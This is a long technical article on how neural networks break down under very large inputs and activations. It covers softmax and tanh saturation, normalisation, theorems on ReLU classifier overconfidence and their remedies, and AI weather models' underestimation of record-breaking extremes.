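# How neural networks break down under very large inputs and activations

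## What large values do inside a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts the multipliers until the outputs fit a set of examples. While processing these examples, the network handles only numbers of a certain size, so training doesn't determine what it should do with numbers a thousand times larger. Such numbers can occur when a faulty sensor sends a reading far above anything in the training data, or when a researcher deliberately adds a huge vector to a model's internal state. Some networks also produce enormous values in ordinary operation.

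Very large values often make a network's answer worse. They can also make a classifier certain without grounds, cause a language model to repeat one word, or make a training run collapse. Some very large values are harmless, and some are necessary for the network to work. Much of this variation depends on which components the values pass through, because some components preserve their size and others remove it entirely.

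### Layers, logits and attention

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, write a standard layer as two steps:

a_i = Σ_j w_ij x_j

y_i = f(a_i + b_i)

Here x is the layer's input, the weights w and biases b are the numbers that training adjusts, and f is an activation function, a fixed function that the layer applies to each number separately. Without f, any stack of layers would reduce to one multiplication plus a constant. An "activation", by contrast, is any number, or vector of numbers, that the network computes internally for a given input. A vector h has a direction and a magnitude. Its magnitude, also called its length or norm and written ‖h‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (300, 400) have the same direction, but the second has 100 times the magnitude.

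An image classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Nearly all large language models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), starts with one vector for each, and revises these vectors in a series of blocks. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector for a token the residual stream. It has hundreds to tens of thousands of entries and is the sum of the starting vector and the output of every layer so far. They point out that whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A huge value from an early block can therefore still be present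 many blocks later.

Each block has a feed-forward layer, which handles every token separately, and an attention layer, which moves information between tokens. Attention computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. The attention score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, divided by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key. Softmax turns a token's scores into weights that add up to one, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. After the last block, a final matrix converts the stream into a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

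### Five components and a growing input

The table multiplies the input of each component by a factor c.

| Component and starting input | c = 1 | c = 10 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU of 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| tanh of 1 | 0.76 | 0.999999996 | 1.00 |
| Softmax of scores 2, 1, 0 (largest probability) | 0.67 | 0.99995 | 1.00 |
| RMSNorm of (3, 4) | (0.85, 1.13) | (0.85, 1.13) | (0.85, 1.13) |
| 16-bit storage of 1,001 | 1,001 | 10,008 | overflow |

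ReLU, the function max(0, x), has no upper bound. In a stack of ReLU layers without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number c multiplies the output by exactly c. Biases break this proportionality for small inputs, but their size is fixed, so they matter less as the input grows. The logits of a ReLU classifier therefore typically grow in proportion to the input far from the training data. The gaps between the logits grow too, so softmax assigns nearly all the probability to one class.

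The function tanh, which older networks used widely, levels off at 1 and −1 as inputs grow in size. This is called saturation. The slope of tanh is 0.42 at an input of 1, about 0.01 at 3 and less than 0.0002 at 5. Inputs of 10 and 1,000 therefore produce almost the same output, and the difference between them is lost to later layers. Training also multiplies the corrections it passes backwards by these slopes, so almost no correction gets through when the slope is near zero.

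Softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs, so scores of 1,002, 1,001 and 1,000 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Scaling up the scores widens the differences, and the largest score ends up with almost all the probability. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) describes this saturation and says the gradients are near zero for every position except the maximum. The exception looks like a mistake, because the derivative of a probability p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), which also goes to zero as p approaches 1. Saturation matters less at the network's output. The usual training loss there, cross-entropy, has a gradient with respect to each score equal to the probability minus the target, so a confident wrong answer still gets a strong correction. Attention layers are in the middle of the network, where cross-entropy doesn't offset the vanishing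 gradient in this way.

Transformers divide attention scores by √d_k to keep large dot products from pushing softmax close to picking a single token. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. Vaswani and colleagues used keys with 64 entries, so under these assumptions the raw scores would have a typical size of 8, and dividing by √64 brings it back to 1. In 2017 they only suspected that large dot products caused trouble in softmax, based on an earlier finding that unscaled dot-product attention performed worse than another kind of attention when d_k was large. Later textbook accounts such as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) give the same explanation more firmly, and place the problem early in training. The queries and keys of a trained network need not stay independent or keep unit variance, so the scores can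 still grow later despite being divided by a constant.

RMSNorm works on a whole vector. Zhang and Sennrich proposed it as a cheaper substitute for LayerNorm, an older operation that also subtracts the mean of the entries. It divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which for a vector h with d entries comes to

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h/‖h‖

and then, in practice, it multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Multiply h by any positive number and the norm underneath grows by the same factor, so the result does not move. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, a 2025 paper, proves a geometric version of this: the output always lies on an ellipsoid that depends on the gains alone. The removal of size is deliberate. Zhang and Sennrich conjectured that insensitivity to scale was what made LayerNorm useful, and that subtracting the mean contributed little. Their experiments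 fit the idea. On one English–German translation test, a recurrent network scored 21.7 on BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) without normalisation, 22.6 with LayerNorm and 22.4 with RMSNorm.

Normalisation removes the effect of rescaling a whole vector, but it does not protect a network from a large value added to only part of the vector. Such an addition changes the vector's direction, and this still affects the output after normalisation. For example, RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). Adding 10 to the first entry changes the output to (1.35, 0.42), and adding 100 instead changes it to (1.41, 0.05). The second entry of the input is still 4, but it has nearly vanished from what the next layer receives.

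The effect of normalisation also depends on where it is applied. The original transformer normalised the residual stream itself after each addition. Many later models instead normalise a copy of the stream on its way into each layer, which leaves the stream free to grow. Because the layer's input then has a standard size, its output does not grow with the stream, and once the stream is very large, each further addition can change its direction only slightly. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of most of their analysis for simplicity, which is reasonable for tracing which layer passes information to which, but an analysis of magnitude must include it.

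The last row of the table results from how computers store numbers, not from what the network has learned. The common 16-bit format float16 keeps only about three significant digits. Between 8,192 and 16,384 it can hold only multiples of 8, so 10,010 becomes 10,008. Its largest finite value is 65,504, and a number much larger than that overflows, meaning it becomes infinity.

### The comparison with strong fields in physics

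Physicists have dealt with a similar problem for a long time. In a weak electric field, the charges inside a piece of glass shift by an amount proportional to the field: twice the field, twice the shift. More generally, physicists write the response P as a power series in the field E,

P = ε₀(χ₁E + χ₂E² + χ₃E³ + …)

where ε₀ is a constant of nature and the coefficients χ belong to the material. While E is small the first term accounts for nearly everything. Under an intense laser the later terms begin to matter, and at still higher intensity the series stops being a useful description at all. Physicists call such a response non-perturbative. Higuchi (2014), in *Strong-Field Perspective on High-Harmonic Radiation from Bulk Solids*, uses the phrase "strong-field phenomena" for effects of this type, among them high-harmonic generation, in which a material under a laser pulse emits light at many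 multiples of the laser's frequency. A more familiar change of kind is the spark. Air insulates well until the field reaches roughly 30,000 volts per centimetre, and then it conducts.

"Strong-field" is a borrowed term when applied to neural networks. Machine learning has no established term that covers all the effects of large values, and researchers study each effect under its own name, mostly without reference to the others. The word "field" has also entered the subject separately. *A Correspondence Between Random Neural Networks and Statistical Field Theory* (Schoenholz, Pennington and Sohl-Dickstein, 2017) describes random networks with tools from statistical physics. In statistical physics, a field is a quantity with a value at every point, such as an average over many small magnets, and it doesn't have to be applied from outside.

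The comparison is still useful because it shows that a breakdown need not have a single threshold. *High-order harmonic generation from gapped graphene* (2016) compares the power series with a full calculation for one material and one laser. As the field rises, the series fails first for the third harmonic, then for the second, then for the first. There is no obvious reason to expect a single threshold in a network either, where one output may go wrong long before another.

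The comparison with glass fits ReLU networks badly, because they become more linear at large magnitudes, while glass becomes less linear. A ReLU network's output consists of linear pieces joined at corners. Any straight line through the input space eventually passes the last corner, and beyond it the output changes at a constant rate.

The closest thing a network has to a weak-field regime is probably the range over which a straight-line approximation predicts its response to a small push. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests a formula for how far one can push a model's activations along a direction before that approximation fails. Among the examples where the measurement was conclusive, the predicted and measured distances had a correlation of between 0.49 and 0.80, depending on the model. The limit is therefore partly predictable,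 but it is also easy to exceed. Across 43 combinations of model, layer and method, the approximation failed on 52% to 100% of inputs at the strength tested, with a median of 92%. A model can still produce sensible output after the approximation fails.

### Input size near a critical point

*Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues, 2026) applies the physics of phase transitions to deep tanh networks with random weights, before any training. How a signal changes from layer to layer depends on the variance of the weights, σ_w² (scaled for the width of the layers). Below 1, the signal fades. Above 1, a weak signal grows until the flattening of tanh limits it. At exactly 1, in a very wide network without biases, the signal keeps its strength. This is the critical point, like the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. The paper defines a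 susceptibility, which measures how much the signal changes when σ_w² changes slightly. In theory, the susceptibility becomes infinite at the critical point, but in a real network it has a finite peak nearby.

They then raised the magnitude of the input from 0.1 to 1 to 1.7. The susceptibility peak fell and moved towards larger weight variances, and the setting with the cleanest critical statistics moved with it, from 1.005 to 1.025 to 1.05. The exponents of those statistics hardly changed, which Ghavasieh and colleagues attribute to the input acting directly only on the first layer. They conclude that ordinary networks of this type begin somewhat off the critical point, because practitioners usually standardise their data to a magnitude of about 1.

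This is a real effect of magnitude, but a modest one. The inputs span a factor of 17, the networks have learned nothing yet, and the susceptibility concerns changes in the weights, so a lower peak does not mean that a network has stopped responding to its input. There is a further complication in the measurement. The authors count an "avalanche" as a run of layers in which the signal stays above the strength of the original input, which means that raising the input also raises the bar, and some of the shift may come from that. They do find that susceptibility peaks track the point where training starts to succeed, with correlations of 98% and 99% on two standard image datasets. Those correlations come from varying the biases, however, and don't show that larger inputs make training harder. (In their own analogy it is the biases that play the part of an external field.)

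### Telling a breakdown from a larger error

What one can learn from a large value depends on where it comes from. If it arrives with the input, the input is unlike the training data, and the practical question is whether the network's answer can be trusted. An experimenter who adds a vector to the residual stream chooses both its direction and its size, and may have put the model in a state that no text would produce. Incoherent output is then weak evidence about how the model behaves in normal use. Large values that the network generates itself are present during normal, successful operation or build up during training, and the first thing to establish is whether they do any harm.

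In a qualitative breakdown, the kind of behaviour changes, for instance because the output no longer depends on the input. A larger error alone is not a breakdown. If a model's temperature forecasts run one degree too low on warm days and three degrees too low on very hot ones, the error is gradual, because the forecasts still rise with the heat.

An error curve alone may not show that an output has stopped responding to its input. If tanh(x) is used to estimate x, the error is about 9 at x = 10 and about 99 at x = 100. The curve rises smoothly, with no jump, even though the output stays close to 1 over nearly the whole range. To detect this, one has to check whether the output itself still changes when the input does.

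The basic experiment for studying large activations is a magnitude sweep. The experimenter picks a starting activation h and a direction u of length 1, runs the network on h + αu for increasing values of α, and records each output. Repeating the sweep from several starting activations shows whether their outputs stay distinct or converge as α grows. If they converge, the added vector has swamped the information that distinguished the inputs.

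Readers can interpret the result only if the experimenter reports α relative to a reference scale and says whether the sweep adds a vector or multiplies the existing one. The reference is usually the typical norm of the activations at that place in the network, because α = 10 is enormous where vectors have length 1 and trivial where they have length 1,000. The choice between adding and multiplying matters because, just before an RMSNorm, multiplying h by 1,000 changes nothing, while adding a vector 1,000 times as long as h in a different direction almost erases h.

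When a network itself produces a large value, reducing that value step by step to find where the output gets worse is often more informative than increasing it.

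## Classifiers and regressors far outside their training range

The simplest magnitude sweep multiplies one classifier input by a factor t and lets t grow. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost every starting input, a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 as t grows, where confidence is the largest probability that softmax gives to any class. The starting input need not resemble the training data and can be random noise.

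### Why confidence tends to 1

When the pattern of ReLU units that are on (positive) or off (zero) is fixed, the network is an affine function (a multiplication plus a constant), f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row per class. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides, and there are finitely many regions because the network has finitely many units. The same is true of networks with convolutional layers, residual connections and max pooling.

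The regions are also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. A ray from the origin therefore can't leave a region and come back. Because there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually reach one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the logit of class k at the input tx is t(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V. Each logit is linear in t, so the logit with the largest slope increases relative to each of the others at a constant rate. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

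Suppose a classifier's logits for two classes are 0.2t + 1 and 0.1t + 2, where t is the length of the input vector and its direction stays fixed. The first logit exceeds the second by 0.1t − 1, so the probability of the first class rises with the input's length alone, from 0.27 at t = 0 to 0.5 at t = 10, 0.98 at t = 50 and 0.9999 at t = 100.

The theorem requires that V have no two identical rows in any region. If the two steepest classes had the same row, the gap between them would stay constant and they would go on sharing the probability. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network like that, unless its output is constant anyway. The condition would fail in a region where every unit of some layer is off, since V is then zero. The "almost" in "almost every input" allows for the infinitely rare directions in which two different rows give exactly the same slope.

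Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, doesn't help here. It divides all the logits by a constant T, usually chosen to make a classifier's confidence match its accuracy on held-out data. With T = 10, the first class in the example gets a probability of only 0.71 at t = 100, but it reaches 0.9999 again at t = 910, because dividing the logits by ten leaves their slopes unequal. Rejecting predictions below some confidence threshold also fails, because these predictions are above any reasonable threshold.

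The theorem does not specify how large t must be before confidence becomes dangerously high. That value depends on the network and the direction, and it might be 2 or a billion. Pixel values have a maximum, so a large enough t produces something that is no longer an image. Strictly speaking, the theorem applies only to unbounded inputs.

Many inputs, such as time, have no such ceiling. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) extends the theorem to the case where only some of the inputs grow. Its network predicts a patient's disease stage from a brain scan and a date. If the scan stays fixed while the date changes, the scan adds a constant to the first layer, as a bias does, and the theorem applies to the remaining input. However, the proof omits the requirement that the slopes with respect to time alone differ between classes. A network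 that ignored the date could meet the stated condition, but changing the date would not affect its confidence. This omission probably doesn't matter for a forecaster that uses the date.

### Noise, unrelated images and scaled noise

Hein and colleagues also tried two training methods meant to lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs. In confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), half of each training batch consists of noise images, and the loss penalises high confidence on them. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) first shifts each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to find the nearby version on which the network is most confident, and then penalises high confidence on that version.

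The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Confidence should be 10% when an input gives no evidence for one class over another.

| Images shown to the network | Plain training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from other classes (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
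| Classrooms (LSUN) | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

Neither method reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. The test error was 8.87% for plain training and for CEDA, and 8.44% for ACET. The perfect scores on noise are the weakest evidence in the table, because the test noise was generated the same way as the training noise. ACET's 11.2% in the last row is better evidence, because the search took 200 steps at test time, compared with 40 in training. Neither method had any effect on photographs of unfamiliar objects. Training on noise seems to help with noise and with images that look very unlike photographs of objects, which apparently include house numbers but not classrooms.

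All these images have the same range of pixel values as the training data, so they don't test the effect of magnitude. In a separate experiment, Hein and colleagues tested the theorem directly by multiplying random noise by the smallest factor that brought confidence to 99.9%. For plainly trained networks, the median factor was 1.5 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 28.1 on SVHN, 8.1 on CIFAR-10 and 9.9 on CIFAR-100, so high confidence can occur quite close to the training range. ACET raised the factor to 49.8 on SVHN and 45.3 on CIFAR-10, and to 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, which is large enough to solve the problem there in practice. On CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. Such a factor existed in every case, as the theorem requires.

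They then clipped the scaled noise to the valid pixel range. At a factor of 8.1, this leaves about 88% of the pixel values at their maximum, so the image is mostly white with darker specks. The plain networks still gave more than 95% confidence on 98.7% to 99.9% of these images, depending on the dataset, so keeping pixels within the valid range does not by itself prevent overconfidence. With ACET, the share of images above 95% confidence was zero on MNIST and CIFAR-100, 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and 50.2% on SVHN.

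An older type of network doesn't have the problem in the first place. A radial basis function network computes each logit as a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Far from every training point, all the bumps and therefore all the logits are close to zero, so softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues show that confidence is within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training point exceeds (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)), where A measures how much the weights differ between classes. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, a distance of 2.2 is enough to bring confidence down to 11%. Raising A to 10,000 increases this distance only to 3.4. Hein and colleagues called getting a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem.

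### Straight lines in regression

A regression network has no softmax at the end, so the growth appears directly in its output. Having finitely many regions guarantees only that the output eventually becomes linear. In experiments reported in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that this happened almost at the edge of the training data. When they fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range, along directions from the origin, R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) was always above 0.99.

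"How Neural Networks Extrapolate: From Feedforward to Graph Neural Networks" proves that two-layer ReLU networks become linear along any direction from the origin. The proof assumes the "neural tangent kernel" regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and training takes infinitely small steps. At a distance t from the origin, the slope differs from its final value by an amount of order 1/t. The proof does not cover deeper networks, but the same pattern appeared in experiments that varied depth, width, learning rate and batch size.

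A high R² here means that the predictions lie close to a straight line, so they can be accurate only if the true function is also close to linear. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks failed outside the training range on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. The networks did well on linear functions, but only when the training data covered every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input was constant throughout training or some inputs were always negative, even though the target was still linear. A ReLU network can have a different slope on each side of the origin, and examples from one side don't determine the slope on the other.

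Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. Tanh networks level off, so they extrapolated a tanh-shaped target well if the training range was wide enough, but extrapolated the other targets badly. Two-layer networks whose units square their input could extrapolate a quadratic, but four-layer ones could not, because repeated squaring produces polynomials of higher degree. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) makes the general point that, beyond the data, a network indefinitely extends the affine or saturated piece it had at the boundary. The computation is the same as on familiar inputs, so the output gives no indication that the input is outside the training range.

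Far outside the training range, a ReLU regressor's error usually grows, but the regressor doesn't break down, because its output still changes linearly with the input. If a softmax is applied to the same linear outputs, the resulting probabilities stop changing.

Transformers also lose accuracy on numbers far larger than those in their training data. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) tests transformers on inferring a linear function from a few examples in their input. For a model trained on inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.000009 at the training scale, 0.04 at twice that scale, 4.29 at five times and 27.06 at ten times. The error rises partly because the targets also get larger. But even if the inputs and coefficients both grew tenfold, the squared error of a model with constant relative accuracy would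 rise by a factor of 10,000, and here it rose by a factor of about three million.

A wider training range helps up to a point. A model trained between −5 and 5 had an error of only 1.61 at scale 10, but its error at scale 1 was 0.01, about a thousand times that of the narrower model. Training between −100 and 100 led to large errors even inside the training range. The paper does not attribute this last failure to the architecture, since such a wide range also makes the targets enormous and training harder.

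### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They found that as inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs moved towards a constant, which was usually close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, this guess is the frequency of each class in the training data, so with ten equally common classes, each gets a probability of 10%.

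The evidence is fairly broad, covering eight datasets (mostly images, plus Amazon reviews), three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers. The unfamiliar inputs included noisy and blurred photographs, sketches, and skin images from patients in other countries. Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each set was by training a small classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The better this classifier did, the closer the main network's outputs were to the constant.

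Kang and colleagues attribute this behavior to shrinking features, the activations inside the network. After training, each weight matrix responds strongly only to the few directions in which the features of the training data lie. Features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so each multiplication shrinks them, and the shrinkage accumulates over the layers. The output then depends little on the input and mostly on the biases. When Kang and colleagues set a late layer's input to zero, the networks produced roughly the best constant guess.

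The theorem and the drift are compatible because Hein and colleagues increase the input's length while keeping its direction fixed, whereas Kang and colleagues change its direction and leave its length more or less alone. Kang and colleagues' theory also assumes inputs of length at most 1. The networks in that theory have no biases in their hidden layers, so multiplying the input by 1,000 multiplies the features by exactly 1,000. If an unfamiliar image produces features at a tenth of the normal strength, scaling it up 1,000 times produces features at 100 times the normal strength. Shrinkage makes the slopes in the theorem smaller but doesn't make them equal. In the earlier example, cutting the gap from 0.1t − 1 to 0.01t − 1 raises the t needed for a confidence of 0.9999 from 100 to 1,000.

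The experiments of Hein and colleagues show both effects. Their plain MNIST network had an average confidence of 99% on digits and 46% on noise, much as Kang and colleagues would predict. But multiplying noise (of a slightly different kind) by 1.5 was typically enough to raise the network's confidence to 99.9%. The drift towards the constant is also often incomplete. The plain CIFAR-10 network was less confident on noise than on real photographs, at 82.5% against 94.9%, but still far above the 10% that the constant would give.

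Kang and colleagues report two exceptions, both of which support their explanation because the features grew. In the first, digits altered to fool the classifier moved its outputs away from the constant. The second involved a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blur moved its outputs towards the constant, as usual, but speckles of impulse noise made its features larger and its age estimates higher. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

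They also used the drift to make a network abstain on unfamiliar images. They trained it to predict the reward for each choice, which was 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that drifts towards the constant will abstain. It abstained more often as the images got stranger, while an ordinary classifier almost never did. This is a simple safeguard against strange images of normal size. It's unlikely to work against very large inputs, because the rewards predicted by a ReLU network also become linear as the input grows, and the predicted reward for some class may well rise above the one for abstaining.

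### Networks with normalisation

The theorem of Hein and colleagues covers networks whose pieces are all affine, but most recent architectures contain a normalisation layer such as LayerNorm, which is not affine. If everything in a network passes through a LayerNorm, the outputs of the later layers stay bounded however large the input is, so the gap between two logits can't grow without limit. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, and add that BatchNorm gives no such protection, because after training it rescales by fixed amounts, using averages saved from training.

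Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single LayerNorm anywhere in a regression network keeps the expected output within a fixed limit for every possible input. The proof uses the same infinitely wide idealisation as Xu and colleagues, and the limit depends on the training data. Without a LayerNorm, the output grows without limit for some training sets. The guarantee depends on training by gradient descent, because no single limit covers all the weights that would fit the data equally well. The limit can also be loose, because it grows with the number of training examples.

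The tests used small networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. On three one-dimensional problems, the predictions of the network without LayerNorm continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those of the networks with LayerNorm soon levelled off. A more practical test used measurements of 45,730 proteins. The networks were trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested on larger ones. On the larger proteins, R² was 0.50 with LayerNorm and 0.31 without. On proteins in the training size range, the two were nearly equal, at about 0.60 and 0.58. The position of the LayerNorm made no difference.

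Levelling off is the better guess for large proteins, but it would be wrong for a quantity that keeps rising, and Ziomek and colleagues say that stable extrapolation need not be correct. A limit on the logits also protects classifiers less than it seems to. It prevents confidence from converging to 1 as inputs grow, but still allows a confidence of 0.9999, which takes a gap of only about 9 between logits. Levelling off is also a kind of breakdown, because the network gives almost the same answer for an input 100 times too large as for one 10,000 times too large.

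### Changing how the network expresses doubt

Training on out-of-distribution examples, as CEDA and ACET do, is still an active line of work. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) describes it as a widely adopted strategy, with examples made from noise, corrupted images, mixtures of classes or unrelated datasets. The theorem still applies if such training is used alone, because it changes only the ReLU network's weights. Rashid and colleagues illustrate this with a small two-class problem in which, after such training, confidence first falls with distance from the data and then rises again.

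One remedy adds an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its logit is a weighted sum of the squares of the last layer's features, with positive weights. The ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features and the extra one in proportion to their squares, so the extra logit eventually becomes the largest. In ReLU networks, this provably happens for almost every input if it is scaled up far enough.

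Here too, "in the end" may mean only at large t. If we add a third logit of 0.001t² − 5 to the worked example, the first class still has a probability of 0.9999 at t = 100, and the extra class doesn't overtake it until t is about 227. Between these points the network is as overconfident as before. Rashid and colleagues therefore train the extra class on a separate set of unfamiliar images. This should bring the crossing point closer, but how close must be found by experiment rather than proved.

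The Bayesian remedy starts from the fact that the training data never determine the weights exactly. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the single set of weights by a bell-shaped distribution around it and average the predictions. For two classes, a good approximation is to divide the logit gap m by a factor that depends on its standard deviation s:

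z = m / √(1 + πs²/8)

Confidence is then 1/(1 + exp(−|z|)). As the input grows, m and s both grow in proportion to it, so z approaches a constant and confidence levels off below 1. This requires a distribution over only the last layer's weights, so the method takes little compute, and adding it to a trained network does not change the predicted class.

Far from the data, confidence levels off below 1, at a value that depends on the ratio of m to s. The limit is 83% if m equals s, 96% if m is twice s, and 99.97% if m is five times s, so at high ratios the overconfidence largely remains. Assuming a wider spread of weights lowers these figures, but it also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs, where high confidence is justified. Kristiadi and colleagues prove their results only for two classes and rely on experiments for more.

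Another approach measures how common an input's features were in training. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts how single cells respond to interventions, estimates the density of the training data in feature space and treats it as the evidence behind a prediction. As the input grows, the features of a ReLU network tend to infinity, where the density tends to zero, so the evidence also tends to zero. The proof requires the rows of V to be independent, a stronger condition than having no two alike. The method is similar to a radial basis function network, but it is applied to the features inside a modern network.

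Hoffmann and Klein applied the last-layer Bayesian method to patient data. They trained on scans and disease scores from 2005 to 2008, then predicted the disease stage of some participants from that period at visits between 2016 and 2025, so time was far outside the training range. They report that the method substantially improved these long-term predictions and was competitive with other methods within the training period. The later test data include only 92 observations from 2016 to 2022 and 11 from 2023 onwards. They also set the assumed spread of the weights using a small fraction of out-of-sample data, which a clinic making a real forecast wouldn't have.

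## AI weather forecasts of record-breaking events

Conventional weather forecasts come from computer models that solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. Since 2022, neural networks that learn from about forty years of past weather have matched or beaten these physics-based models on most standard scores. A typical network takes the state of the global atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, then uses that prediction as its next input to forecast further ahead. The equations still apply when a place gets hotter than ever before, but a network's training does not guarantee that its forecasts will remain accurate.

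Record-breaking weather is only slightly outside the training range compared with the scaled inputs of the last section. A new heat record usually beats the old one by a few degrees at most. Researchers disagree about whether forecast values keep rising as the weather gets more extreme, as a ReLU regressor's straight line would, or level off near the highest values in the training data.

### The evidence for a ceiling

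The main evidence for levelling off comes from *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; the title of the August 2025 preprint began with *Numerical models* instead). The paper compares three neural networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). All four are deterministic, meaning they give a single value for each place and time.

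The networks were trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Zhang and colleagues found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month in every land cell of a quarter-degree grid. Any value beyond these in 2020 counted as a record. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave can account for many of the heat records.

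Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast is made), and all three networks had smaller wind errors. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at nearly every lead time. The gap was widest for forecasts up to a few days ahead, and the results for 2018 were the same. The networks also predicted fewer records than occurred.

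The neural networks' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, mainly because their predictions were too mild. HRES's error was nearly constant for cold records, and it tended to underestimate heat and wind only slightly. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, which would be a form of saturation.

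The networks have no strict ceiling at the old record, because they do forecast new ones. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, with 1979 to 2019 as the baseline. Two days ahead, GraphCast forecast 3,888 heat records, FuXi 4,616 and Pangu-Weather 4,728, while ERA5 contained 7,754. The paper reports that roughly 70% of the networks' forecast records were real. The networks thus forecast fewer records than occurred, and their forecasts may still fall short by more than they should.

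### Why a good forecast falls short on records

Some underestimation of record-breaking events is unavoidable when a network is trained to minimise squared error, because it learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the most extreme one.

Suppose the outcome is x = m + e, where m and e are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The forecaster knows m, but nobody can know e in advance. The best forecast is m, and it has no bias because the outcomes on all days with the same m average m.

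On days when the outcome was x, m and e each average x/2, because they follow the same distribution and contribute to the sum in the same way. The forecasts for those days therefore average x/2, which is too low by 1 when x = 2 and by 2 when x = 4. The shortfall grows in proportion to x, even though the forecaster uses all the available information and has no trouble with large values. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, with the forecaster's information fixed, an ideal mean forecast is too low on average for outcomes above a threshold, and that raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall.

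A real ceiling would add to this effect. If the forecaster in the example never went above 2, the average shortfall would be about 2.3 at x = 4 and 4.0 at x = 6, compared with 2 and 3 without the ceiling. The shortfall grows in both cases, so growth alone isn't evidence of a ceiling. Detecting one would require knowing how fast the shortfall would grow without it, which depends on how predictable the weather was.

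But this selection effect doesn't explain why HRES did better than the networks. HRES is a single run of a physics-based model, so it follows one possible course of the weather instead of averaging over many. In the example, such a run would be m + e′, where e′ is a new draw independent of e. On days with outcome x, such runs also average x/2, and the extra noise makes their typical error larger than that of the ideal forecast. If HRES has smaller errors on records, it must contain more information, forecast more extreme values in general, or share some bias with the data used as the truth.

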